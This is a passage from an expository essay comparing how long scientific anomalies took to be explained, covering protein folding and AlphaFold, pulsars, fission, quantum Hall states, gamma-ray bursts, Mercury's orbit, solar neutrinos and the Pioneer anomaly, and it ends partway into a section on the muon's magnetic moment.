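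A computer simulation can follow a single molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms for a few millionths of a billionth of a second according to Newton's laws, and repeating. Simulating one millisecond of motion takes hundreds of billions of these steps. D. E. Shaw Research in New York built a supercomputer, Anton, for this purpose. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, surrounded by water molecules, with the same force equations for all 12.

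The simulations were not given the proteins' structures, but the chains still folded into the right ones. For eight of the 12 proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the experimental one. The team then simulated each protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly, in runs of between 100 microseconds and one millisecond. The runs totalled about 8 milliseconds and contained more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

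Most of the proteins took on roughly their final layout early, when they also formed some local structures and a few key contacts between distant parts of the chain. Most other contacts formed later. The regions that formed first were usually those that already tended to take their native shape in the unfolded chain. The team compared the folding pathways within each of 11 proteins, leaving out the smallest protein. In nine, the pathways shared more than 60% of the native contacts present at any given time, so the team treated each protein's pathways as variations on one route. The other two clearly had two routes each.

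These results count against the simplest funnel picture, in which folding is equally likely to start anywhere along the chain, but they do not show that every protein has one fixed pathway. Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013) used published simulations to argue in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations* that the contacts present in the final structure largely determine the route. A funnel shaped by these contacts could still have one favoured path.

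The simulated proteins were also unusually small and quick to fold, and Bustamante and colleagues point out that simulators have chosen or even engineered their proteins for these qualities. One of the original 12 had an unstable native structure in the simulation, and the team had to replace it with a relative. Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute between funnels and foldons unresolved. They hope to settle it by holding single molecules between laser traps and checking whether the same intermediates appear in the same order every time.

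### From CASP to AlphaFold

Researchers could improve their predictions without settling that dispute. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind contest held every two years. The organizers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published. Research groups submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the real structures.

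Early progress came from both better algorithms and more data. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of known structures, grew from about 1,600 entries in 1994 to 19,000 in 2002. The best methods searched it for a protein with a similar sequence, or for fragments to piece together. Progress then slowed. In 2012 Dill and MacCallum estimated that only about 10% of contest proteins had a prediction accurate enough to begin designing a drug, by which they meant a score above 85 out of 100.

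At the 2020 contest, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next-best group's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. When two amino acids touch, a compensating mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so correlated changes are a clue to which parts of the protein are close together. The network's 48 blocks refine one set of numbers for the sequences and another for the pairs of amino acids. A final module turns these into coordinates, and the network repeats the process several times, each time using its previous result as an input. Its designers trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, so it relied on decades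 of laboratory work that was not available to theorists in the 1970s.

DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work (Harvard Medicine, 2024). They shared it with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

### Whether AlphaFold solved the folding problem

Moult said at the end of the 2020 contest that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) claimed only that structure prediction was solved, in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*. Moore and colleagues rejected the broader claim in a February 2022 *Science* article, with a title describing the folding problem as "not yet solved", according to IUCr's *The protein folding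 problem is solved. But the debate continues*.

Much of this dispute is about which question people mean. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, accept that AlphaFold predicts structures but compare it to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. The network learned from chains that had already folded, and it does not give the pathway by which a chain folds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that the network also does not use a compact theory from which one could derive a structure.

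Researchers also disagree about what counts as a solution. Moore and colleagues hold that a solution must predict structures from physics and chemistry, so even a perfect pattern-finder would not qualify. Chen and colleagues agree, and liken AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The comparison is generous to AlphaFold, because Kepler's laws fit on a page and AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters. Physicists in the 1950s did not accept even the short London equation as an explanation of superconductivity. By the same standard, AlphaFold predicts the native structure but does not explain folding.

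### Have the networks learned physics?

AlphaFold might still contain an explanation that nobody has extracted. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026), Kaustav Mehta, an independent researcher, looked for one by weakening and slightly smoothing the parameters in a growing number of the network's blocks and recording how the predicted structures changed. For ubiquitin, a well-studied protein of 76 amino acids, the contacts between amino acids in the folded structure broke in the same order as when chemists unfold the real protein. Random parameter changes of equal size produced broken chains instead.

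The method worked less well on the other two proteins. KaiB, part of a bacterial clock, can switch between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts only one, and none of five separately trained versions of the network recovered the other. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, the five versions gave five different results. Even the ubiquitin result is about which contacts are most stable, and Mehta makes no claim about the order in which they form. Evolution tends to preserve a protein's stable core, so the network could have learned these contacts from evolutionary patterns without representing the forces involved.

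Mehta also cites work by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold 2 without related sequences or known structures to copy. Its successive predictions resembled a folding process, with intermediate structures consistent with experiments. This is better evidence that the network has learned something about folding itself.

Other recent work suggests the opposite. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that AlphaFold and a similar network can still predict much the same structure after mutations that should physically alter it. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) explains that such networks do not explicitly learn energies, which limits their ability to predict how a mutation affects a protein's stability. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that a model trained only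 on structures can reproduce them by memorizing features that do not generalize. In tests, one model did well at both reconstructing structures and other tasks only after it also learned to predict energies.

The networks have probably learned many of the regularities of stable proteins, and perhaps a rough version of the energy surface. They probably haven't learned physics that biologists can rely on for unfamiliar sequences. Anyone can inspect AlphaFold 2's parameters and rerun it, yet researchers still disagree about what it has learned.

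### A separate lag for each question

The table divides two of the three questions further, because scientists have explained the general principle in each case but not the details.

| Question | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sequence determine the shape? | 1936 or 1958 | 1961 | 25 or 3 years |
| By what rules does it do so? | 1958 | Open | More than 68 years |
| How can folding be fast at all? | 1968 | 1992–1997 | 24–29 years |
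| What route does a given protein take? | 1968 | Open | More than 58 years |
| How can one compute the shape? | 1958 or 1961 | 2020 | 62 or 59 years, to a working method |

The first row depends heavily on the start date. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the 1930s, citing a 1936 paper by Alfred Mirsky and Linus Pauling. But in the 1950s biologists were only beginning to ask how genetic information becomes a shape. According to *Crick's sequence hypothesis*, Francis Crick recalled that in 1958 he had simply assumed the chain folds itself so that he could set the question aside. The answer, like the fit of the continents, looked important only in retrospect. According to Encyclopedia.pub, a student at Yale had already found it in the mid-1950s, but neither she nor her supervisor thought it especially significant, and it went unpublished.

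When AlphaFold 2 appeared, DeepMind called it a solution to a 50-year-old challenge, counting from Anfinsen's Nobel lecture in December 1972. By then Anfinsen had already shown, in outline, that a protein's sequence determines its structure. The 50 years therefore run from that result to a successful prediction method, and a list of explained anomalies shouldn't record them as the time it took to explain folding. The rules by which sequence determines structure and the routes proteins take as they fold are both censored cases, because neither has been fully explained yet. Which of these questions is the right comparison for deep learning depends partly on whether alignment needs explanations or only reliable predictions.

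## Discoveries explained within months or a few years

Researchers explained pulsars, nuclear fission and the first fractional quantum Hall state within about two years of discovering them, although all three were unexpected. A list of only superconductors, turbulence and proteins would therefore wrongly suggest that hard anomalies always take decades to explain.

### Pulsars

In July 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a "bit of scruff" in the data from a new radio telescope, according to Astronomy's *Feb. 24, 1968* (2026). By 28 November, the date usually given for the discovery, she and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, knew that the signal consisted of pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. They announced the discovery on 24 February 1968. *Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source* (Hewish et al.) reported that the period was constant to one part in ten million, and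 tentatively suggested that the source was a vibrating white dwarf or neutron star. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star about the size of the Earth. A neutron star packs more than the Sun's mass into a ball some 20 kilometres across, and in 1968 nobody had knowingly observed one.

Other teams, in Manchester and California, could check the discovery at once because they already had equipment for weak, rapidly varying signals. That August, Maran and Cameron wrote in *Pulsars* that theorists were "baffled" but could already rule out many models. Theorists considered three kinds of natural clock: a vibrating star, a pair of orbiting bodies and a rotating star.

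The four known pulsars had periods between 0.25 and 1.34 seconds. Vibrating neutron stars were too fast to explain them, with periods of about a millisecond. Vibrating white dwarfs were too slow, because their simplest and longest vibration takes at least about 1.6 seconds. A white dwarf could vibrate faster in an overtone, however, so this model remained possible for a while. Orbits were a less plausible explanation. Two white dwarfs would take too long to circle each other even if they touched, and two neutron stars would lose energy to gravitational waves so quickly that astronomers would have seen the period change. Tides would tear apart a solid satellite of a neutron star if it were more than 10 metres across.

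Rotation has a limit too. A star that spins too fast throws off matter at its equator. Setting the force of gravity there equal to the force needed to keep matter moving in a circle gives the shortest possible period for a star of average density ρ:

$$P_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{3\pi}{G\rho}}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant. This is about half a millisecond for a neutron star and about one second for the densest white dwarfs.

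*Rotating Neutron Stars as the Origin of the Pulsating Radio Sources* (Gold, May 1968) proposed that a pulsar is a spinning neutron star whose magnetic field sweeps a beam of radio waves around like a lighthouse. The pulses varied greatly in strength but always arrived on time, which makes sense if the star's rotation sets the timing and something else sets the brightness. Gold predicted that pulsars would slow down slightly but steadily as they lost energy, and that astronomers would find many with shorter periods.

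Maran and Cameron, writing after Gold, still treated this model as one of several. They objected that it could not account for a flicker in visible light that Maran's group had reported from the first pulsar. Astronomers using the much larger Palomar telescope had looked for the flicker in May and found nothing.

Both of Gold's predictions came true within months. In late 1968 astronomers found pulsars in the remnants of two exploded stars, with periods of 0.089 seconds in Vela and 0.033 seconds in the Crab Nebula. The formula above implies that a star rotating once every 0.033 seconds must be at least 130 billion times as dense as water, roughly 900 times too dense for a white dwarf. David Richards and John Comella then found that the Crab pulsar's period was growing by about 36 nanoseconds a day, according to *Radio Observations of the Crab Nebula Pulsar*.

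That tiny change allowed a much stricter test. A body with moment of inertia *I* (its resistance to changes in rotation) and period *P* loses rotational energy at the rate

$$W = \frac{4\pi^2 I}{P^3}\,\frac{dP}{dt}$$

A neutron star's moment of inertia, *I*, is about 10<sup>38</sup> kg m². The pulsar's period, *P*, grows by 36 nanoseconds a day, or 4.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds per second, so the power it loses, *W*, is about 4.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> watts. Astronomers already knew that the Crab Nebula needed about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> watts to keep shining, but not where that power came from. Dividing *P* by twice its growth rate, *dP/dt*, also gives a rough age for the pulsar of about 1,250 years. Observers in China recorded the supernova that formed it in 1054.

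Astronomers took about 15 months, from November 1967 to February 1969, to explain what pulsars are and where their energy comes from. Gold left open how pulsars produce their radio waves, and Beskin (2018), in *Radio pulsars*, reports that astronomers still had no consensus on this after 50 years.

### Theory that was already available

Pulsars were explained so quickly partly because the right explanation was already "in the theoretical inventory", as Trimble put it. Baade and Zwicky had proposed neutron stars in 1934, suggesting "with all reserve" that an exploding star leaves one behind. In the 1960s theorists added strong magnetic fields to the idea. According to *Millisecond Pulsars in Close Binaries* (2015), Franco Pacini pointed out two weeks before the discovery of pulsars that a spinning, magnetized neutron star would give off electromagnetic waves. Gold still had to combine these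 ideas and connect them to the pulses.

Neutron stars were not yet a settled belief. Trimble notes that in 1934 most astronomers took neither neutron stars nor Zwicky very seriously, and Maran and Cameron were still calling neutron stars hypothetical in 1968. It seems that a theory can shorten the time needed to explain a discovery as long as somebody has worked it out and published it, even if few scientists believe it.

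Physicists explained nuclear fission even faster. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms weigh little more than half as much. Until then physicists had seen nuclei lose only small fragments. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch had an explanation by the new year. Physicists already pictured a nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. In uranium, the electrical repulsion between protons nearly cancels that tension, so one extra neutron can make the drop stretch and split. Meitner calculated that the two pieces would weigh less than the original by about a fifth of a proton's mass, equivalent to some 200 million electronvolts of energy. This matched the energy the pieces would gain by repelling each other. Frisch detected the fragments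 less than a month after the barium result. However, Enrico Fermi's group had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and mistaken the products for new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Counted from 1934, the explanation took more than four years, but for most of that time physicists didn't know they had an anomaly.

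### The fractional quantum Hall effect

If a current flows along a thin sheet in a magnetic field, the field pushes the electrons to one side and produces a voltage across the sheet. Dividing this voltage by the current gives the Hall resistance, which normally rises smoothly with the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that in a very cold sheet it rises in steps instead. On each step, or plateau, it equals

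$$R_H = \frac{h}{\nu e^2}$$

where *h* is Planck's constant, *e* is the electron's charge and ν is a whole number. The highest of these plateaus, at ν = 1, is about 25,800 ohms.

Physicists could explain whole numbers by considering electrons one at a time. In a strong field, an electron can have only certain energies, called Landau levels, and the number of places in each level is proportional to the field. The quantity ν is the number of levels the electrons fill. When they exactly fill a level, the next electron has to go into a higher one, and this energy gap makes the state stable. Small changes in the field create a few extra electrons or empty places, which get stuck on impurities and so leave the Hall resistance unchanged.

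In October 1981 Daniel Tsui and Horst Störmer, using samples that Arthur Gossard had helped to make, found a plateau at ν = 1/3, which they reported in 1982. Its resistance was three times von Klitzing's highest value, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*. At this filling two-thirds of the places in the lowest level are empty, so adding an electron should take almost no energy, and there should be no energy gap to produce the plateau. Bertrand Halperin explained in *Theory of the Quantized Hall Conductance* that the gap had to come from the repulsion between electrons. But perturbation theory had no single state to start from. Without the repulsion, every arrangement of electrons within the level has the same energy, and even ten electrons in 30 places have about 30 million arrangements.

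Robert Laughlin, then at Livermore, published an answer in May 1983. He did not derive it from the equations, but wrote down a wave function with the right properties:

$$\Psi = \prod_{j<k}(z_j - z_k)^3\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_j \frac{|z_j|^2}{4\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *z*<sub>j</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub> + *iy*<sub>j</sub> is the position of electron *j* as a complex number, ∏ means a product over all pairs, and ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field, about 7 nanometres in the experiment. The squared size of Ψ gives the probability of each arrangement of the electrons.

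The formula describes a liquid in which electrons are unusually unlikely to be close together. As two electrons approach each other, the probability of that arrangement falls as the sixth power of the distance between them, so halving the distance divides it by 64. In a full level, the exponent in the formula is 1 instead of 3, and halving the distance divides the probability only by 4. The exponent has to be odd because quantum mechanics requires Ψ to change sign when two electrons swap places. The exponent also sets the filling, ν. When the product for *N* electrons is multiplied out, the highest power of any one *z* is 3(*N* − 1). Each power of *z* corresponds to one place in the level, so *N* electrons spread over about 3*N* places, and ν is 1/3. Laughlin compared his formula with an exact calculation for three electrons, and the two were almost identical.

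Laughlin's wave function also implies particles with a third of an electron's charge. Multiplying Ψ by (*z*<sub>j</sub> − *z*<sub>0</sub>) for every electron makes a hole in the liquid at the point *z*<sub>0</sub>. The result is zero whenever an electron is at *z*<sub>0</sub>, so the electrons keep away from it. Making three holes at the same point gives the factor (*z*<sub>j</sub> − *z*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>3</sup>, the same factor that an additional electron at *z*<sub>0</sub> would have contributed. Three holes therefore leave room for one electron, and each hole has a charge of *e*/3. The electrons remain whole, but the liquid is thinner around each hole, by a third of an electron in total.

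A second argument gives the same charge without using the formula for Ψ. Slowly adding one quantum of magnetic flux, *h*/*e*, through a point in the sheet drives charge away from that point, in an amount equal to the flux times the Hall conductance:

$$q = \frac{h}{e}\times\frac{e^2}{3h} = \frac{e}{3}$$

In 1981, Laughlin had used a similar argument to explain von Klitzing's whole numbers, and Physics Today's *Physics Nobel Prize Goes to Tsui, Stormer and Laughlin* (1998) describes that argument as an ingredient of the later theory. He too could draw on existing ideas, but he had to find the central idea himself.

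Laughlin's explanation was published 19 months after the discovery. Experimenters took much longer to measure the fractional charge directly. Vladimir Goldman and Bo Su did so in 1995, and in 1997 groups in France and Israel found that the noise in a weak current was what carriers of charge *e*/3 should produce. Most physicists had accepted Laughlin's account long before these measurements, partly because it also explained other plateaus, such as the one at 1/5. One could still argue for a lag of 14 or 16 years by counting to the direct measurements.

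### The unexplained state at 5/2

In 1987 experimenters found a plateau at ν = 5/2, where two levels are full and a third is half full. Laughlin's formula cannot describe a half-filled level, because it requires an odd exponent and half filling would need an exponent of 2. In 1991 Gregory Moore and Nicholas Read proposed a different state, in which the electrons form pairs somewhat like those in a superconductor. The holes in this state would have charge *e*/4 and would be "non-Abelian", meaning that swapping them changes the state of the whole system in a way that depends on the order of the swaps. Engineers would like to use this property to protect information in quantum computers.

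Theorists now have three leading candidates: Moore and Read's original state, called the Pfaffian, and two relatives, the anti-Pfaffian and the particle-hole Pfaffian. All three give the same Hall resistance and the same charge of *e*/4, which experimenters confirmed in 2008, so the measurements that worked at 1/3 cannot distinguish them. The Pfaffian and anti-Pfaffian also have exactly equal energies if the electrons stay within the half-filled level, so the choice between them depends on small effects of the other levels, which are hard to calculate.

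The candidates differ in how well the edge of the sheet conducts heat, and measurements published in 2018 matched the particle-hole Pfaffian. In *Observation of Time-Domain Braiding of Non-Abelian Anyons at ν = 5/2 State* (2026), Alkalay, Park and colleagues reached the same conclusion from electrical noise. They passed a sparse beam of quarter-charge particles through two narrow gaps. Each particle splits into a charged piece and a neutral piece, which travel in opposite directions, and the team measured the noise from each. The noise from the charged pieces clearly favoured the particle-hole Pfaffian over the anti-Pfaffian. The noise from the neutral pieces, which are the non-Abelian ones, fitted both candidates within experimental error.

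Calculations have generally disagreed with these experiments. In *Non-Abelian quantum Hall states at strong Landau level mixing*, Graham, Abouelkomsan and Fu (2026) used a neural network as the wave function and adjusted it only to lower the energy. They didn't specify which state to expect, and the result was a non-Abelian state that most resembled the anti-Pfaffian. However, they simulated at most 21 electrons in a perfectly clean sheet, with all spins aligned, whereas real samples have impurities and electrons of both spins in the lowest level. They still call the nature of the 5/2 state an open question. It is a censored case, unexplained after 39 years, and belongs to the same family of effects that Laughlin began to explain in 19 months.

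### Gamma-ray bursts

American satellites built to detect secret nuclear tests recorded a flash of gamma rays from space in July 1967, the same month Bell noticed her first pulsar trace. Scientists at Los Alamos announced the discovery of such bursts in 1973. Astronomers did not learn even how far away the bursts were until 1997, about 24 years later. Trimble cites an incomplete count of 118 proposed explanations by 1994. Most astronomers had meanwhile settled on a wrong one, that the bursts came from events at the surfaces of old neutron stars in the Milky Way.

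The missing measurement was distance. Detectors on Earth or in orbit record only the energy *F* arriving per unit area, while the energy released by a source at distance *d* that shines equally in all directions is

$$E = 4\pi d^2 F$$

A burst of the same brightness therefore needs about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much energy at 10 billion light-years as at 300 light-years, so theorists could propose anything from a disturbance on a nearby star to the collision of two stars in a distant galaxy. Astronomers could not find the distance because most bursts last only seconds and gamma-ray detectors located them too roughly to show where to point an ordinary telescope.

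Neutron stars were a reasonable guess for the source of gamma-ray bursts. Astronomers had just explained pulsars as neutron stars, which could also release enough energy to produce the bursts if they were close, and some bursts seemed to show signs of a strong magnetic field. From 1991, a NASA satellite found that bursts came equally from all directions, although sources in the disc of the Milky Way should have been concentrated along it. Many astronomers responded by proposing that the neutron stars were in a huge halo around the galaxy.

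In February 1997 the satellite BeppoSAX found a fading X-ray glow after a gamma-ray burst and located it precisely within hours, which let astronomers find a glow in visible light. In May they obtained a spectrum of the glow from another burst. Gas along the way had absorbed some of the light, and the absorbed wavelengths showed that the light had been travelling for about seven billion years. Within months, most astronomers abandoned models that placed the bursts in the Milky Way.

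Measuring the distance to gamma-ray bursts did not show what caused them. By 2003 astronomers had firmly linked the longer bursts to the collapse of massive stars, and in 2017 they observed a short burst from two merging neutron stars. These explanations came 30 and 44 years after the bursts were first reported in 1973.

### What the fast cases have in common

In all three fast cases, theorists had most of the necessary ideas before the discovery. This was also true of gamma-ray bursts, which took longer to explain. Stirling Colgate had predicted gamma rays from exploding stars in 1968, and theorists were discussing merging neutron stars by the 1980s. Existing theory can even delay an explanation. Neutron stars had successfully explained pulsars, so they seemed the natural source of the bursts too, and this delayed the bursts' explanation.

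Each of the quickly explained discoveries also included a precise fact that ruled out most rival explanations. The short, steady period of pulsars ruled out nearly everything except compact stars, the plateau at exactly 1/3 ruled out theories that treated electrons separately, and barium could only have come from a large piece of a uranium nucleus. Astronomers had plenty of data on gamma-ray bursts, but the bursts varied widely in length and shape, and without knowing how far away they were, astronomers could rule out few explanations.

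Researchers could repeat the observations that were explained quickly whenever they liked. Pulsars keep pulsing, and physicists could cool another sample or irradiate more uranium. But most gamma-ray bursts never recur, so astronomers had to wait for a new one and observe its afterglow before it faded.

Quick tests of the leading idea were available less consistently. Gold's prediction was confirmed in nine months and Frisch's experiment took days, but confirming the fractional charge took more than a decade, and physicists accepted Laughlin's theory without waiting for it. Nobody could test the leading explanation of gamma-ray bursts decisively before 1997.

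Once there are plausible explanations, the most important of these conditions is probably a measurement that can distinguish between them. Astronomers had no such measurement for gamma-ray bursts for 24 years. Physicists had none for the 5/2 state until 2018, although experimenters can reproduce the state at will and theorists have had a detailed proposal since 1991. Measurements were not enough to explain superconductivity, though. Physicists had precise, repeatable data for decades before anyone thought of the right kind of pairing.

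## Anomalies that fitted existing theory and anomalies that needed a new one

Physicists explained pulsars and nuclear fission with theories they already had. Other anomalies stayed unexplained until somebody changed the theory, and we might expect these to take longer. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked on one of each kind. He explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune. He then tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by predicting another planet, but no such planet exists.

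### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's position, calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. He could not make one orbit fit both the observations since the planet's discovery in 1781 and older ones by astronomers who had mistaken it for a star, so he discarded the older ones. Within about ten years, Uranus's position no longer matched his tables. Some astronomers suspected an undiscovered planet. George Airy, later Britain's Astronomer Royal, thought Newton's law might not hold exactly so far from the Sun.

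Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravitation was right. He supposed that an unseen planet lay at about twice Uranus's distance from the Sun, then adjusted its mass and orbit until its pull accounted for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. In September 1846 Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place, so the anomaly took 25 years to explain. John Couch Adams had made similar calculations in England, and *The History of Astrometry* (2012) notes that people still argue about how much credit he deserves.

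Trimble recounts that Le Verrier then set out to explain every other discrepancy in the solar system. By 1859 the one that remained was in Mercury's orbit. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds a century further than Newton's law predicted, and the modern value for this excess is 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the excess takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

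Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter. A country physician, Edmond Lescarbault, had recorded a dark spot crossing the Sun that spring, and Le Verrier believed him and named the planet Vulcan. According to Trimble, this was at least the majority view for a couple of decades. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed crossings from 1761 to 1865. But no single orbit fitted all the reports, and astronomers failed to confirm the planet during solar eclipses, when they could search the sky near the Sun. The hypothesis failed because of these observations, not the mechanics, since Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, calculates orbits and masses with which such a planet would produce the whole excess.

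Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/*r*<sup>2+δ</sup> instead of 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, a planet's perihelion advances by about πδ radians on each orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall noted that a δ of 0.00000016 would account for Mercury's unexplained advance. But the same δ would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

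Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. For a planet on an orbit of average radius *a* and eccentricity *e* (a measure of how elongated the orbit is), the theory gives an extra advance per orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass and *c* is the speed of light. For Mercury, *GM* is 1.327 × 10<sup>20</sup> m³/s², *a* is 5.79 × 10<sup>10</sup> m and *e* is 0.206, so

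$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi\times1.327\times10^{20}}{(2.998\times10^{8})^2\times5.79\times10^{10}\times0.958} \approx 5.02\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians}$$

Einstein's formula predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances an extra 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Hall had chosen δ, his change to the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law, to fit Mercury, but Einstein's formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives only about 8 arcseconds a century for Venus, which explains why Mercury had seemed a special case.

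The advance of Mercury's perihelion took 56 years to explain, or somewhat longer if we count until most astronomers accepted the explanation. Trimble finds that a standard textbook firmly supported Einstein by 1926. In the 1960s Robert Dicke briefly reopened the matter by arguing that a slight flattening of the Sun caused part of the advance.

### Missing neutrinos from the Sun

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, which also releases neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Raymond Davis looked for them with a large tank of chlorine-based cleaning fluid in the Homestake mine in South Dakota. Occasionally, a neutrino would turn a chlorine atom in the tank into argon. In 1968 he reported a rate of at most 3 solar neutrino units (one unit is one capture per second for every 10<sup>36</sup> target atoms). John Bahcall and his colleagues had predicted 7.5 ± 3.3, according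 to *The Solar Neutrino Problem*. As the uncertainties shrank, the measured rate stayed at about a third of the prediction.

*Solar neutrinos* (2025) recounts that, for a decade or more, the most common explanation was a mistake in the model of the Sun. This was reasonable because the number of neutrinos of the kind most important to Davis's detector varies as roughly the 22nd power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, as *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) explains. A centre only 5% cooler than the model assumed would have produced about two-thirds fewer of them (0.95<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.32).

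In 1969, Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed that some solar neutrinos change type on their way to Earth, which was the right kind of answer. The Sun makes electron neutrinos, the only type Davis's tank could detect, so he would miss any that changed. Few physicists took up the idea, and for two decades nobody but Davis produced solar neutrino data. Bahcall and Davis recall in *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy* that they tried hard to interest others in doing different experiments.

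The Japanese detector Kamiokande confirmed the shortfall in 1989, but it detected almost half the predicted number of neutrinos (Nakahata 2022, *History of Solar Neutrino Observations*). This made it harder to attribute the shortfall to conditions inside the Sun. A cooler centre would reduce the highest-energy neutrinos most, and Kamiokande detected only those. Davis's tank also detected lower-energy neutrinos, so its shortfall should have been smaller than Kamiokande's, but it was larger.

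Physicists also hoped that gallium detectors would settle the matter. *Solar Neutrinos* gives the predicted rate as 136 units and explains that a result above 69 would point to errors in the solar model, and a lower one to new particle physics. In 1992 one gallium experiment reported 83, but its error of about 20 was too large to decide between the two explanations.

The decisive evidence came from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which used heavy water because one reaction in it detects only electron neutrinos and another detects every type. In 2001 physicists compared Sudbury's first results with those of Super-Kamiokande, Kamiokande's successor. Nakahata calls this the first comparison that did not depend on a model of the Sun. In 2002 Sudbury measured both electron neutrinos and the total on its own. It found 1.76 million high-energy electron neutrinos per square centimetre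 per second and 5.09 million of all types, close to the 5.05 million that the solar model predicted.

The model of the Sun was correct. Neutrinos can change type in this way only if they have mass, and the standard theory of particle physics had treated them as massless. The explanation took 33 or 34 years and required physicists to alter that theory, but they kept quantum mechanics and relativity, on which it rests. The change was larger than adding a planet but much smaller than replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

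### The Pioneer spacecraft

In 1998 John Anderson and colleagues reported that the space probes Pioneer 10 and 11 were slowing down slightly more than expected as they left the solar system. The unexplained acceleration towards the Sun was 8.74 × 10<sup>−10</sup> m/s², about a ten-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface. Many physicists saw it as a possible sign that the law of gravity fails at large distances.

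A duller possibility was heat. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that emits more heat in one direction recoils in the other. If *P* is the excess power in one direction and *m* is the spacecraft's mass, the acceleration is *P*/*mc*. For a mass of about 250 kg, the power needed is

$$P = 8.74\times10^{-10}\times250\times3\times10^{8} \approx 66\ \text{watts}$$

Each probe's plutonium generators gave off about 2,580 watts in 1972, so an imbalance of less than 3% would have been enough.

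The discoverers had considered heat, but in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, Anderson, Lau and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the heat models proposed so far, because the acceleration looked constant over 11.5 years even though the plutonium was decaying. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* then proposed a better test. The plutonium's output should fall by about 21% over 30 years, and a matching decline in the acceleration would be the strongest support for heat as the cause.

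Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, recovered the probes' temperature and power readings and used blueprints to build a computer model of Pioneer 10 with about 3,300 surface elements. In the model, heat produced about 80% of the observed acceleration. The other 20% was within the uncertainty, most of which came from not knowing how the generators' paint had aged. Longer tracking records also showed that the acceleration was declining, with a half-life of about 29 years. The model's half-life was 37 ± 7 years. Both are shorter than the plutonium's 88-year half-life because the electrical power on board fell faster than the plutonium decayed.

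The Pioneer anomaly took 14 years to explain. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) attributes only about 12% of the anomaly to heat and still calls it a mystery. However, that estimate averages in an older and much simpler heat model, so the 2012 calculation is better evidence.

### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon is a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier. It acts as a small magnet, whose strength physicists express as a number *g*. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory gives *g* = 2 exactly. The true value is slightly larger because other particles briefly appear and disappear around the muon. Physicists express this excess as *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, which they measure to be about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles would also contribute to *a*, and in most theories they would affect the muon's value about 43,000 times as much as the electron's.

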